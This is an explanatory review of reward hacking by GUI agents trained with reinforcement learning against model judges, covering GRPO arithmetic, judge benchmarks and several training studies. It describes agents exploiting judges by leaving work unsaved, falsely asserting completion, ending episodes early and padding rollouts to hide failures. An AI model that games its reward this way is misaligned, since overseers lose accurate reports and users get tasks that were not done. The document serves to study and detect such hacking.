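# Reward hacking of model-judged rewards by GUI agents during reinforcement learning

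## How a model's verdict becomes a reward, and how an agent can exploit it

A graphical user interface (GUI) agent is a model that does tasks on a computer or phone by reading the screen and issuing actions such as clicks and keystrokes. Developers usually first train the agent to imitate recorded demonstrations, and increasingly follow this with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks repeatedly, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In many projects, the reward comes from a second model, the judge, which reads a record of the attempt and decides whether the agent did the task.

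An agent trained this way gets better at whatever earns the judge's approval. Usually that means doing the task, but where the judge makes mistakes, it can also mean exploiting them, which is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

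### One task, from instruction to update

An agent might be given this office task: "In budget.xlsx, add a column with each department's first-quarter total, and save the file." It works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be returned to a saved state, or snapshot, at any time. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks that many later projects build on, uses a typical setup. A configuration file names the snapshot to load and lists the preparation steps, such as downloading the spreadsheet and opening a spreadsheet program. The agent receives a screenshot, responds with an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares itself finished or reaches a step limit.

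A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges for GUI agents, describes it as an instruction followed by a sequence of steps, each pairing a screenshot with the agent's thought and action. The record therefore includes the agent's own commentary.

OSWorld then uses a rule-based check, a script written for that one task, to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Once the agent stops, the system does some tidying, such as saving files or reopening applications, then copies the relevant data out of the virtual machine and runs the script. For the budget task, the script would open the saved file and compare the new column with the correct totals. The checks in *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark that spans desktop and phone systems, parse office documents, query application databases and look in external storage. A judge is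 instead a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It reads the instruction and the rollout and returns a verdict of 1 or 0, or sometimes a graded score.

Rule-based checks and model judges rely on different evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting as a partially observable decision process, in which the machine has an underlying state made up of files, databases, memory and network connections, and the agent gets only observations of it, mostly screenshots. A judge that reads the rollout has access to no more than the agent had. A rule-based check inspects the state itself, or at least the part that its programmer thought to inspect. For example, it can test whether budget.xlsx on the disk contains a new column, while the judge has only a picture of a spreadsheet window.

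In the last step, the training algorithm updates the policy, which is the agent model seen as a rule for choosing the next action. It adjusts the model's weights so that rewarded rollouts become more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about how well a rollout went. Hu and colleagues note that it is typically a single 1 at the end of a successful rollout and 0 everywhere else, for attempts of 50 to 200 steps.

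### Why use a judge at all

One reason to replace rule-based checks, even though they read the state directly, is that somebody has to write one for every task. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with them. A rule cannot list every valid way of meeting a goal, and no rule is possible for an instruction like "draw a picture". Each application needs its own parser, which stops working when the application changes version. Stored answers also go out of date, as when a task asks for the name of a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one. Sun and colleagues add that a check needs a live machine to inspect, so it cannot score rollouts recorded earlier.

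*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a project that made this choice. The tasks were too varied to check the system state for each one, so the team compared two existing judging methods on rollouts from 500 randomly chosen tasks and had expert annotators review the verdicts. One, a voting method called ZeroGUI, agreed with the experts 76.6% of the time, and the team built its reward on the other.

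The set of tasks that need a judge is shrinking. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a tension between using rewards that a program can verify and covering many kinds of software, and much current work tries to ease it. *SCALECUA* (2026) presents a pipeline that has produced more than 24,000 verifiable desktop tasks. Language models propose each task, write an executable check for it and test the check by running it. Open-ended requests and live websites remain hard to cover this way, and they are a large part of what people would want an agent for.

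### Reward hacking and ordinary judge error

When a model judges a GUI agent, reward hacking is learned behaviour that the judge accepts but the task's real outcome does not support. The formal definition that Wang and colleagues take from earlier work is narrower, because it requires that optimising the imperfect reward lowers performance on the true objective. But a GUI agent can keep improving at real tasks while a growing share of its reward comes from tasks it only appears to complete, and it would be strange not to count that as reward hacking.

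A judge's error counts as reward hacking only if an agent has learned to exploit it, since judges also make mistakes when no training is taking place. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, compared its judge with two human annotators on 518 intermediate checkpoints and found strong agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge still accepted some failures, mainly where the history made an action look successful while another window covered the actual state, but no agent had learned to put a window there.

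A failed rollout that the judge accepts is a false success. (Sun and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for runs in which the agent declares the task complete.) A judge's precision is the share of accepted rollouts that succeeded, and its recall is the share of successful rollouts that it accepts.

False successes do not automatically multiply once training starts. The best evidence for this comes from coding, where a test suite replaces the judge and lets some wrong programs through. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked these naturally occurring errors during training and found no overall amplification. It also found that close to half of the leaked reward went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could have been predicted, a pattern hidden by the average. Whether GUI judges behave like those test suites has to be tested.

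An agent can exploit a judge in three main ways. The examples here are invented.

- **A screen that looks finished.** In the budget task, the agent types the totals into a new column and stops without saving. The last screenshot shows a correct spreadsheet. The file on the disk has not changed.
- **Success asserted in text.** A user asks for location access to be off for a weather app. The agent cannot find the permissions page, goes back to the home screen and writes that location access is now off. Nothing in the final screenshot contradicts it.
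- **An episode that ends early.** The task is to submit a travel claim on a company website. The agent clicks "Submit" and ends the episode at once, before the page reloads with a message that a receipt is missing. The evidence of failure never enters the rollout.

In practice the two forms overlap, since an agent that stops early will normally also say that it has finished. Wan and colleagues' judge labels a step "false_claim" when the agent reports an incomplete task as complete and no earlier wrong action caused the failure. Sun and colleagues found that judges tend to accept failed runs and rely more on the agent's narrative than on the screen, which makes them vulnerable to false claims of completion.

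### What the training algorithm does with a false success

Hu and colleagues name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as the dominant algorithm for training GUI agents online, that is, on fresh attempts in a live environment. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each rollout's reward is compared with the rest of its group. For rollout i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

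Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

Now suppose the agent attempts the budget task eight times and fails every time. In one attempt it leaves the unsaved column on the screen, and the judge accepts that one. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. Their mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and their standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.331. The accepted rollout gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65. Each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

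Every number would be the same if the agent had really saved the file in that one attempt, because the formula uses only the rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

A perfect judge would have given all eight rollouts a reward of zero. The standard deviation would then have been zero, and the group would have had no effect on the policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls such a group silent, because it has no contrast between rewards from which to compute an update. The judge's single mistake created that contrast, so the group now pushes the policy towards leaving the file unsaved.

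DeepSeekMath also assigns the same advantage to every token of an output, and Wan and colleagues, who train GUI agents with groups of eight rollouts, assign it to every step of a rollout. Opening the right file, typing the totals and declaring the task complete instead of saving the file each get +2.65. An honest attempt that saved the file with one wrong total gets −0.38, the same as an attempt that never found the file.

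The false success gets an advantage as large as +2.65 because the judge accepted only one of the eight attempts. If it had accepted four, each of those would have got +1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division. The false success then gets +0.875 and the others −0.125, so training still reinforces the false success, but less strongly.

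A lone false success gives a strong signal about its own rollout, +2.65, but the group's update as a whole is moderate. Bay and Yearick prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the whole group's update equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average accepted and average rejected rollout. For a given difference, the seven-to-one group therefore moves the policy less than an evenly split one, because its standard deviation is 0.33 rather than 0.50. A false success becomes serious when it recurs in the same way.

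### Why hard tasks are dangerous

The share of rewards that are false depends heavily on how hard the task is. Suppose the agent completes a task 2% of the time, and the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate (the share of failed rollouts it accepts), which would be good figures for a judge. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 20 succeed and the judge accepts 18 of them. The other 980 fail, and the judge accepts 49 of those. So 49 of the 67 rewarded rollouts, about 73%, are failures.

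The same judge looks very different on easier tasks:

| Real success rate | Accepted rollouts that are false |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 1% | 85% |

This is a reason to be careful with precision figures from benchmarks. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, 43% of rollouts succeed. A judge with the error rates assumed here would have a precision of about 93% on that benchmark, but 27% on the hard task.

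If rollouts and errors are independent, about 43% of groups of eight on the hard task contain at least one accepted rollout and so produce an update. In roughly two thirds of those groups, no rollout succeeded. Assuming independence is optimistic, since Gupta and Joshi cite evidence from text tasks that checking failures cluster within a group.

Training on such a task need not go wrong, though random errors do slow learning down. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a checker that errs at random. They showed that in their model, learning goes in the right direction as long as the checker is more likely to accept a real success than a failure. Here it accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, a comfortable margin. The 49 false successes are spread over every sort of failure, and the checker rejects each sort 95% of the time, so on average a failure still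 earns less reward than a success.

Judge errors are more dangerous when they are not random. Suppose the false positive rate starts at the same 5%, but all 49 accepted failures use one trick, in which the agent types the column and never saves it, and the judge accepts this trick every time. The trick now accounts for 49 of 1,000 rollouts and always earns a reward, while real successes account for 20 and earn one nine times in ten. Because the trick is both more common and more reliably rewarded, GRPO will tend to reinforce it faster than real success. As the trick spreads, the false positive rate also rises, because a growing share of the failures are the kind the judge accepts.

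Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors delayed learning. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to correct, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and the model's real accuracy stalled below the level it should have reached. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% in that case, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

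Egashira and colleagues also found that a rewarded pattern was more likely to take hold if the model already produced it often before training. Collapse occurred when a common pattern accompanied wrong answers, while rare patterns that accompanied wrong answers tended to die out. The experiments used short sums with planted errors, which are very different from desktop tasks. But the finding suggests asking, for any weakness in a GUI judge, how often the agent already triggers it before training. Announcing that the task is complete, for example, is a very common behaviour.

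### Judged pass rate, checked pass rate and unconfirmed gain

During training, developers watch a curve of average reward. With a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, this curve shows the judged pass rate, J: the share of training rollouts that the judge accepts. To detect hacking one needs a second number, the checked pass rate, G: the share of the same rollouts that an independent check accepts. Wan and colleagues define both and take the difference between their changes over a run, ΔJ − ΔG. This is the unconfirmed gain, the part of the rise in J that the check does not support. (Rad and colleagues also use the letter J, for an unrelated measure of a checker's accuracy.)

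The hard task shows why J is not enough to tell whether an agent has improved. Before training, the agent succeeds 2% of the time and J is 6.7%. J could reach 39% in two ways. In the first, the agent improves to a 40% success rate and the judge's error rates stay the same. In the second, the agent still succeeds 2% of the time but has learned a trick that the judge accepts. The two runs can have identical reward curves. An accurate check would show G rising by 38 points in the first run and not at all in the second, which makes the unconfirmed gain about −6 points in the first and +32 in the second.

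The subtraction uses changes in J and G because their levels don't show whether the agent is exploiting the judge. J was already 4.7 points above G before the agent had learned anything, because of ordinary judge error. A strict judge can also keep J below G for a whole run while the agent is learning to fool it.

The honest run's unconfirmed gain is negative because, when the judge's error rates stay fixed, J rises by only 0.85 points (recall minus the false positive rate) for each point of real improvement. Honest progress alone therefore cannot produce a positive unconfirmed gain if the check is correct. A positive figure means that the judge's error rates on the agent's current rollouts have shifted.

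That shift is often hacking, but it can be harmless. The agent may have learned to leave its finished work visible, so the judge now recognises successes it used to miss. The rule-based check can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues had a person blindly review 71 rollouts on which a strong judge and the rule-based check disagreed, and the person agreed with the judge on 48. An agent that learns a valid method the check rejects will raise J without changing G. Unconfirmed gain therefore measures possible hacking, and someone still has to inspect the rollouts. In Wan and colleagues' runs, the unconfirmed gain ranged from 2.9 to 25.0 points, depending on the judge.

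A low figure can also mislead, because a trick that gets past both the judge and the check raises J and G together. G can be measured only where an independent check exists, and the tasks that most need a judge don't have one. Researchers can get around this by training with a judge on tasks that do have rule-based checks, and recording the check's verdict without using it in the update.

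## The SeekJudge experiments, in which every rollout was scored twice

Wan and colleagues built a judge called SeekJudge and used it to train agents on tasks that already had rule-based checks. They also trained agents with two judges from other teams, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. In these runs, the judge set the reward. The rule-based check scored the same rollouts, but these scores were not used in training. Comparing the two sets of scores gives the unconfirmed gain, the part of the rise in the judged pass rate that the check does not support.

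The unconfirmed gain varied widely among the three judges. When the agent was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight, general-purpose vision-language model, the gain was 25.0 points under CUAJudge, 4.2 under SeekJudge and 2.9 under OS-Themis. Most of the 25.0 points is probably reward hacking, but some may come from mistakes in the rule-based check.

### The training runs

The tasks came from three parts of OSWorld: Chrome (the web browser), Impress (LibreOffice's presentation program) and OS (the operating system itself). Chrome had 23 training tasks and 23 held-out test tasks, Impress had 24 and 23, and OS had 12 and 12. Wan and colleagues started from two base models, Qwen3-VL-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the latter built for operating computers. They trained a separate policy for each combination of base model, domain and reward, including the rule-based check as a reward for comparison. This made 24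 runs in the main experiment.

Each run used GRPO for 75 steps and took about a day on eight A100 GPUs. At each step the agent attempted eight tasks eight times each, for a total of 64 rollouts per step and 4,800 per run. Because there were so few tasks, the agent returned to each Chrome or Impress task about 25 times and to each OS task 50 times, with eight attempts each time, which gave it many chances to learn what a judge would accept on that task.

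Wan and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which many training setups use to keep the policy close to its starting model. GRPO's clipping still limited the size of each update, but nothing in the objective penalized the agent for drifting far from that model over the whole run.

Training rollouts were limited to 15 actions and test rollouts to 25. The team tested each policy three times on the held-out tasks every 15 training steps, and reported held-out success as the mean of all the tests in a run. This average would partly hide a large drop in performance if one occurred near the end of the run.

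### How the three judges reach a verdict

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, introduced CUAJudge and ran it on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. CUAJudge first extracts the task's key points, which are the requirements for a successful rollout. It then selects the informative screenshots and compares the initial state with the final one. It must cite the screenshots and actions that support its decision on each key point, and it ends with a yes or a no. On 1,444 OSWorld rollouts, it agreed with the rule-based check 87.5% of the time. Its precision ranged by agent from 82.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 42.1% for o3.

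*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the judging of a rollout among four agents. A Selector picks out milestones, which are intermediate states the task requires, such as reaching the camera preview before taking a photo. A Verifier compares the screenshots before and after each milestone and decides whether the GUI agent reached it. A Reviewer looks for missing milestones, lenient criteria and overlooked failures, and can send the list back for another round. A Judge then reads the whole exchange and returns 1 or 0. The framework can run on different vision-language models. In their benchmark tests, Wan and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-VL-8B, which was also one of their two GUI agents.

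SeekJudge also uses four agents, called Condense, Ground, Seek and Analyze, but all four run on a single model. The Seek agent works in rounds, each time either requesting more evidence from the rollout or giving its conclusion, so the judge never has to process every screenshot at once. According to ZJUSCL's *SeekJudge-9B* model card on Hugging Face, the team fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model from Qwen3.5-9B on 45,416 examples and left the part that processes images unchanged.

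SeekJudge's reward is graded, unlike the other two. The model gives the rollout seven scores from 0 to 100, including how much of the goal the agent completed and how reliable the evidence for and against success is. A small regression model, the calibrator, turns these into a single trajectory score. Wan and colleagues fitted it in advance and kept it frozen. The model also assigns each step to one of nine classes, and every class carries a fixed score: +0.15 for completing a sub-goal, for example, and −0.15 for a false claim of completion. The reward is

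R = trajectory score + 2 × (mean of the step scores)

Taking the mean stops an agent from scoring higher by adding steps, but it also makes the penalty for a false claim rather small. In a rollout of ten steps where the other nine score zero, the false claim lowers the mean by 2 × 0.15/10, or 0.03.

It is also unclear how often the judge would apply that penalty. Wan and colleagues compared the framework's step classes with human labels on 254 steps, two of which people had marked as false claims. The framework classed one of the two as a wrong action and the other as a milestone, the class with the highest score. Two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason not to credit SeekJudge's low unconfirmed gain to its false-claim label.

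### What happened to Qwen3-VL-8B

The table shows the averages over the three domains for Qwen3-VL-8B. The rule-based check supplied both success rates.

| Reward used in training | Unconfirmed gain (points) | Success on training tasks (%) | Held-out success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 25.0 | 45.49 | 25.11 |
| SeekJudge | 4.2 | 48.91 | 31.63 |
| OS-Themis | 2.9 | 42.76 | 25.63 |
| Rule-based check | none, by construction | 56.15 | 30.15 |

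On the held-out tasks, the agent trained with CUAJudge did about 5 points worse than the one trained with the rule-based check.

From three pairs of repeated runs, Wan and colleagues estimated that held-out success varies between repeats with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The difference between two rewards, averaged over three domains, therefore has a standard error of about 1.6 points. CUAJudge and OS-Themis both fall short of the rule-based reward by close to three standard errors, so those shortfalls are probably real. SeekJudge's 1.5-point lead over the rule-based reward could easily be due to chance. Wan and colleagues' claim that SeekJudge matches or surpasses the rule-based reward is based on the average over both base models, where the lead is 3.3 points, most of it from UI-TARS.

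Despite the problems with Qwen3-VL-8B under CUAJudge, the judge did not harm held-out performance in every case. UI-TARS's held-out success was 24.50% under CUAJudge and 22.91% under the rule-based reward, which is no real difference.

Held-out success is a poor way to detect hacking. Averaged over both base models, the agents trained with CUAJudge and those trained with OS-Themis each ended with lower held-out success than they had at step 15, while those trained with the rule-based reward improved steadily. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the final averages for the two judges are half a point apart. Only the double scoring shows that under one judge the agent collected a large amount of reward that the check did not support, while under the other it collected very little.

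### Benchmark accuracy did not predict the hacking

A developer would normally test a judge on recorded rollouts before choosing it. Wan and colleagues tested all three judges on OmniGUIRewardBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues assembled from 700 successful and 709 failed rollouts on five platforms. The first two columns below are the published results. The other two are calculated from those results and the numbers of successes and failures.

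| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge, on GPT-5-mini | 90.5 | 78.0 | 8 | 70 |
| OS-Themis, on Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.4 | 63.1 | 8 | 55 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 85.3 | 85.0 | 14 | 71 |

CUAJudge had by far the largest unconfirmed gain in training, even though these figures make it look like the safest choice. It has the highest precision and accepts failures at little more than half SeekJudge's rate. The underlying model does not explain the discrepancy. On CUAStepBench, a benchmark with human labels, CUAJudge's precision was 78.6% with GPT-5-mini and 72.0% with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, both above SeekJudge-9B's 68.6%.

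A likely reason is that a benchmark measures how often a judge is wrong, but not whether its errors share a pattern that an agent can learn. CUAJudge's 8% may consist largely of one repeatable failure, and SeekJudge's 14% of many unrelated ones. The judges also differ in reward format. SeekJudge's graded score may be harder to exploit than a yes or no, in which case the format would explain part of the result that might otherwise be attributed to the judge's accuracy.

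In an ablation on how the reward's format affects learning, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on Impress with three versions of the SeekJudge reward. Held-out success was 35.94% with a yes-or-no reward, 33.62% with a graded one, and 38.84% with the step scores added, against 30.43% under the rule-based reward. Single runs differ by 2 or 3 points by chance, so the ranking of the three versions is uncertain. But the yes-or-no reward also beat the rule-based one, which suggests that SeekJudge's advantage on held-out tasks does not depend mainly on grading.

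### Little hacking, but little learning

OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain, but this does not show that it was the best reward, because UI-TARS hardly changed under it and so had little chance to learn to fool the judge. Averaged over training, the agent succeeded on 17.6% of its training rollouts under OS-Themis, compared with more than 37% under each of the other three rewards.

The last column of the table above helps to explain this. Li and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a policy chooses between a good rollout and a bad one. If the policy picks the good one with probability p, the judge's recall is ρ and its false positive rate is α, the expected reward is

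α + (ρ − α)p

Training therefore pushes the agent toward the good rollout in proportion to ρ − α. On OmniGUIRewardBench, ρ − α is 55 points for OS-Themis and about 70 for the other two judges, and nearly all of that gap comes from OS-Themis's lower recall.

Low recall is especially harmful on hard tasks. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds. At 63% recall, OS-Themis misses that success 37% of the time. If it correctly rejects the other seven as well, all eight rewards are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. SeekJudge misses fewer successes, and because its score is graded, it can still rank the rollouts when it rejects all eight.

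Li and colleagues made OS-Themis strict because a false success reinforces the wrong behaviour. When Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, ran all four agents, adding a Reviewer that acts as a critic raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. These figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 15% to 6%, and that ρ − α, recall minus the false positive rate, rose from about 74 to 76 points. The trade-off was therefore worthwhile, but by this measure the benefit was much smaller than the rise in precision suggests.

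They also warn that if recall falls too far, the agent rarely receives a reward for a real success. In their own tests, OS-Themis on GPT-5-mini had a precision of 95.4% but a recall of only 44.7%. When they removed the final Judge and required every milestone to pass, recall dropped to 5%, because an agent can fail an intermediate step and still finish the task.

OS-Themis can still train an agent. Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-VL-8B on Android tasks, and success on AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark with rule-based checks, rose from 47.6% to 53.4% with an 8-billion-parameter judge and to 54.7% with a 235-billion-parameter one. With 1,024 training tasks, the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 45.3% to 55.6%. Those runs used different tasks from Wan and colleagues' and allowed up to 50 steps per rollout instead of 15, and either difference could explain the better result. The runs show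 that the agents improved, but they don't provide an unconfirmed gain to compare with the 2.9 points. Li and colleagues also list reward hacking as a risk, because an agent could find screens or actions that exploit gaps in the judge's reasoning.

### Adding screenshots made a judge less reliable

Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge to address a weakness that they demonstrated in a separate test. They gave a judge the screenshot that decided whether a rollout had succeeded, then added more screenshots from the same rollout, all in a single pass. Although the judge still had the decisive screenshot, the share of accepted rollouts that had really succeeded (its precision) fell from 56% to 45%.

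An ablation of OS-Themis suggests the same thing. When Li and colleagues removed the Selector and sent every step to the Verifier, precision fell from 92.8% to 79.7% while recall rose from 82.3% to 88.9%. The additional steps made the judge more lenient, which they attribute to a long series of correct but unimportant actions hiding the one failure that matters.

An agent could exploit this to hack its reward. By opening menus, scrolling and revisiting pages, it could hide the evidence of a failure among harmless screenshots. Both tests used recorded rollouts, so no agent learned to do this in them. In the training runs, the limit of 15 actions left little room for padding. The risk would be greater in longer tasks and with judges that process a lot of input in a single request. At 52 screenshots, the largest single request was about 12,000 tokens for SeekJudge, 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000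 for CUAJudge.

### How much of the 25 points is hacking?

Calling the whole gain hacking assumes that the rule-based check is right, but it is sometimes wrong. Wan and colleagues cite XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a revision of OSWorld by its developers that repaired some faulty checks.

The researchers' own evidence that the rule is fallible is a blind review of 71 disagreements between the rule and a judge on rollouts from OmniGUIRewardBench. A person sided with the judge, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on GPT-5.5, in 48 of them. This is good evidence, but it applies only to disagreements with a strong judge. CUAJudge is weaker, so the rule may be right more often when the two disagree. The rollouts also came from other agents, so they don't show what Qwen3-VL-8B learned to do under CUAJudge. Human verdicts aren't final either, since a human expert on CUAStepBench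 had a precision of only 80.3% when scored against the benchmark's own human labels.

Errors in the check could, in principle, explain the whole 25 points. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web rollouts with expert labels, the rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. Given the benchmark's 295 successes and 811 failures, this implies a false positive rate of about 4%. A check with these error rates would show a rise of only 0.52 points for each point of real improvement. If an agent really improved by 50 points, J would rise by 50 under a perfect judge and G by 26, so the unconfirmed gain would be 24 points without any hacking.

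This is unlikely to be the main explanation. It would require an enormous real improvement, but the agents trained with CUAJudge had lower held-out success at the end of training than at step 15. Held-out success is also measured by rule-based checks, so it may be understated, but a check that misses successes at a constant rate would still show a large improvement as a rise. The comparison between judges is stronger evidence. Every run on a given task used the same check, and the agent trained with SeekJudge did better than the CUAJudge agent on both training and held-out tasks. If the check were missing a lot of real progress, the SeekJudge agent should also have shown a large gap, but its unconfirmed gain was 4.2 points.

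One objection to using SeekJudge this way is that it may have learned some of the check's mistakes, which would make the two scores diverge less. Its calibrator learned from labelled rollouts how to combine the seven scores. Those rollouts included OmniGUIRewardBench, which has rule-based labels and takes 741 of its 1,409 rollouts from OSWorld. CUAJudge and OS-Themis had no such calibration.

Wan and colleagues' test for overfitting suggests that the effect is modest. SeekJudge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.0 on OmniGUIRewardBench when they fitted the calibrator only on CUAStepBench, which has human labels, and 85.3 when they fitted it on OmniGUIRewardBench itself. Learning from the rule's labels therefore barely increased the judge's agreement with the rule. The calibrator has only seven inputs and few parameters, so it could not have memorised individual tasks.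 Still, this test used recorded rollouts, and the figure of 4.2 would be more convincing if the calibrator had never used a rule's label.

Success on the training tasks varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The error in the unconfirmed gain may be smaller than that, because J and G come from the same rollouts, or larger, because the gain compares two moments in a run. In either case, gains of 4.2 and 2.9 points are too close to rank, but 25.0 is much larger than both. The experiment cannot show how general the result is, because it covers only 59 training tasks and a judge that held up for 75 steps might not hold up for 500.

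Xue and colleagues' own experiments provide the best evidence that CUAJudge does not always fail. They used it to train the same two base models with GRPO, in three iterations of 75 steps each, and people reviewed 288 of the training rollouts. The judge's precision was 98.0% in the first iteration, 89.1% in the second and 95.8% in the third, or 94.5% overall. Hacking on the scale of 25 points would have made precision much lower in the later iterations. Xue and colleagues concluded that the judge had no shortcuts for the agent to exploit. The data do not fully support that conclusion, because people reviewed only 16 rollouts per application in each iteration and could have missed a trick that worked on only a few tasks.

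The two teams used different tasks and different reference verdicts, so part of the contrast may arise because one judge was checked against human reviewers and the other against rules. Xue and colleagues also generated 256 new training tasks for each application at every iteration and adjusted their difficulty to the agent's ability. Based on the published figures, roughly half of the reviewed rollouts were real successes, which keeps precision high even if the judge's error rates are unremarkable. New tasks also give an agent less time to find a trick that works on only one task, whereas Wan and colleagues' agents trained repeatedly on the same 12 to 24 tasks.

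For comparison, Xue and colleagues trained one agent on a fixed set of Impress tasks. Its success rate on the benchmark was 34.2% after 75 steps and 32.6% after 225, while the agent that received new tasks reached 40.7%. They attribute the decline to overfitting, which is plausible, but a benchmark score cannot distinguish overfitting from reward hacking. Repeating the comparison with J and G recorded on every rollout would distinguish the two.

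## OpenWebRL, where changing the judge produced reward hacking

Wan and colleagues could score every rollout twice because their tasks came with rule-based checks, which tasks on live websites rarely have. In *OpenWebRL*, published in June 2026, Yang, Wu and colleagues trained a web agent on real sites and repeated the training with different judges. The agent improved when the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. When the judge was Qwen3-VL-8B with no such training, the agent earned higher training rewards but did substantially worse in evaluation. Yang and colleagues call this clear reward hacking.

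### Training on live websites

The agent started as Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small vision-language model. Yang and colleagues first trained it on 412 demonstrations by a much larger model, all of which GPT-4.1 had judged successful. They then trained it with GRPO on about 2,200 tasks, without a KL penalty. The main run had 90 iterations with at most 15 steps per rollout, followed by 50 iterations with at most 30 steps. Each update used 48 groups of five rollouts.

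The team collected about 54,000 rollouts, or roughly 25 per task, whereas Wan and colleagues' agents attempted each task 200 or 400 times. If the run with the untuned judge was about as long, its agent had little chance to learn a trick for a single task, so whatever it learned to exploit probably worked across many websites.

### What the judge reads, and when it is asked

The judge receives the instruction, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots and a history of the agent's actions. After each action, the browser software adds a short message about its effect, for example that a search field contains "New York, NY" instead of the text the agent typed. The judge therefore gets some evidence that the agent did not write. The history leaves out the agent's reasoning, so the judge gets the agent's own account mainly from the final answer.

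The prompt instructs the judge to trust the screenshots if they conflict with the history or the answer. It also allows the judge to consider information that no screenshot shows, if it is consistent with the rest of the record. This is reasonable because the relevant page may have appeared before the last three screenshots, but it also makes it possible for the judge to accept an unsupported claim.

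The reward follows a simple rule:

- −1 if the rollout ends because of repeated formatting errors.
- 0 if the format is wrong, the agent runs out of steps or it gives no final answer.
- Otherwise 1 if the judge's verdict is success, and 0 if it is not.

Only an agent that declares itself finished can earn a reward of 1. A stuck agent gets 0 if it keeps trying until the step limit. If it instead submits a plausible answer, it might get 1, and it still gets 0 if the judge rejects the answer. A strict judge gives most of these guesses 0.

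A lenient judge also changes which tasks the agent learns from. Yang and colleagues discard every group whose five rewards are equal, and keep sampling until they have 48 groups with differing rewards. With an accurate judge, this removes tasks that the agent always fails. But if the judge accepts 5% of failures, independently of one another, 23% of the groups on an impossible task have differing rewards and stay in the training batch. If it accepts 30%, 83% of the groups stay. Every positive reward in these groups is false, since the task is impossible.

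### The run with the untuned judge

Yang and colleagues plotted training reward and success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites. The curves were similar for the agents trained with GPT-4.1 and its imitator as judges. The agent trained with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge had a higher reward but a lower success rate. The text does not quantify the gap, and the final results omit this agent, so the gap cannot be compared numerically with the 25.0 points for CUAJudge.

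The runs differed in their judge, so the judge very likely caused the poor result. It is harder to tell whether the agent learned to exploit the judge, because the higher reward curve and lower success rate could in principle both appear without hacking. A lenient judge accepts more rollouts from the first iteration, which raises the reward curve before the agent has learned anything. Its ordinary errors also slow learning, which lowers the success rate.

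Unconfirmed gain would help to separate the two explanations, because it measures change over a run on one set of rollouts. Yang and colleagues instead compared the reward on training tasks with success on benchmark tasks. Training reward and benchmark success can diverge for other reasons, as the team found in two other experiments that did not compare judges. In one, agents that started with and without the demonstrations eventually reached similar training rewards but stayed about 10 points apart in evaluation. In the other, the team replaced GRPO with a method that only imitates the accepted rollouts. Its training reward was competitive at first, but its evaluation success fell below 30%, while GRPO's rose above 50%.

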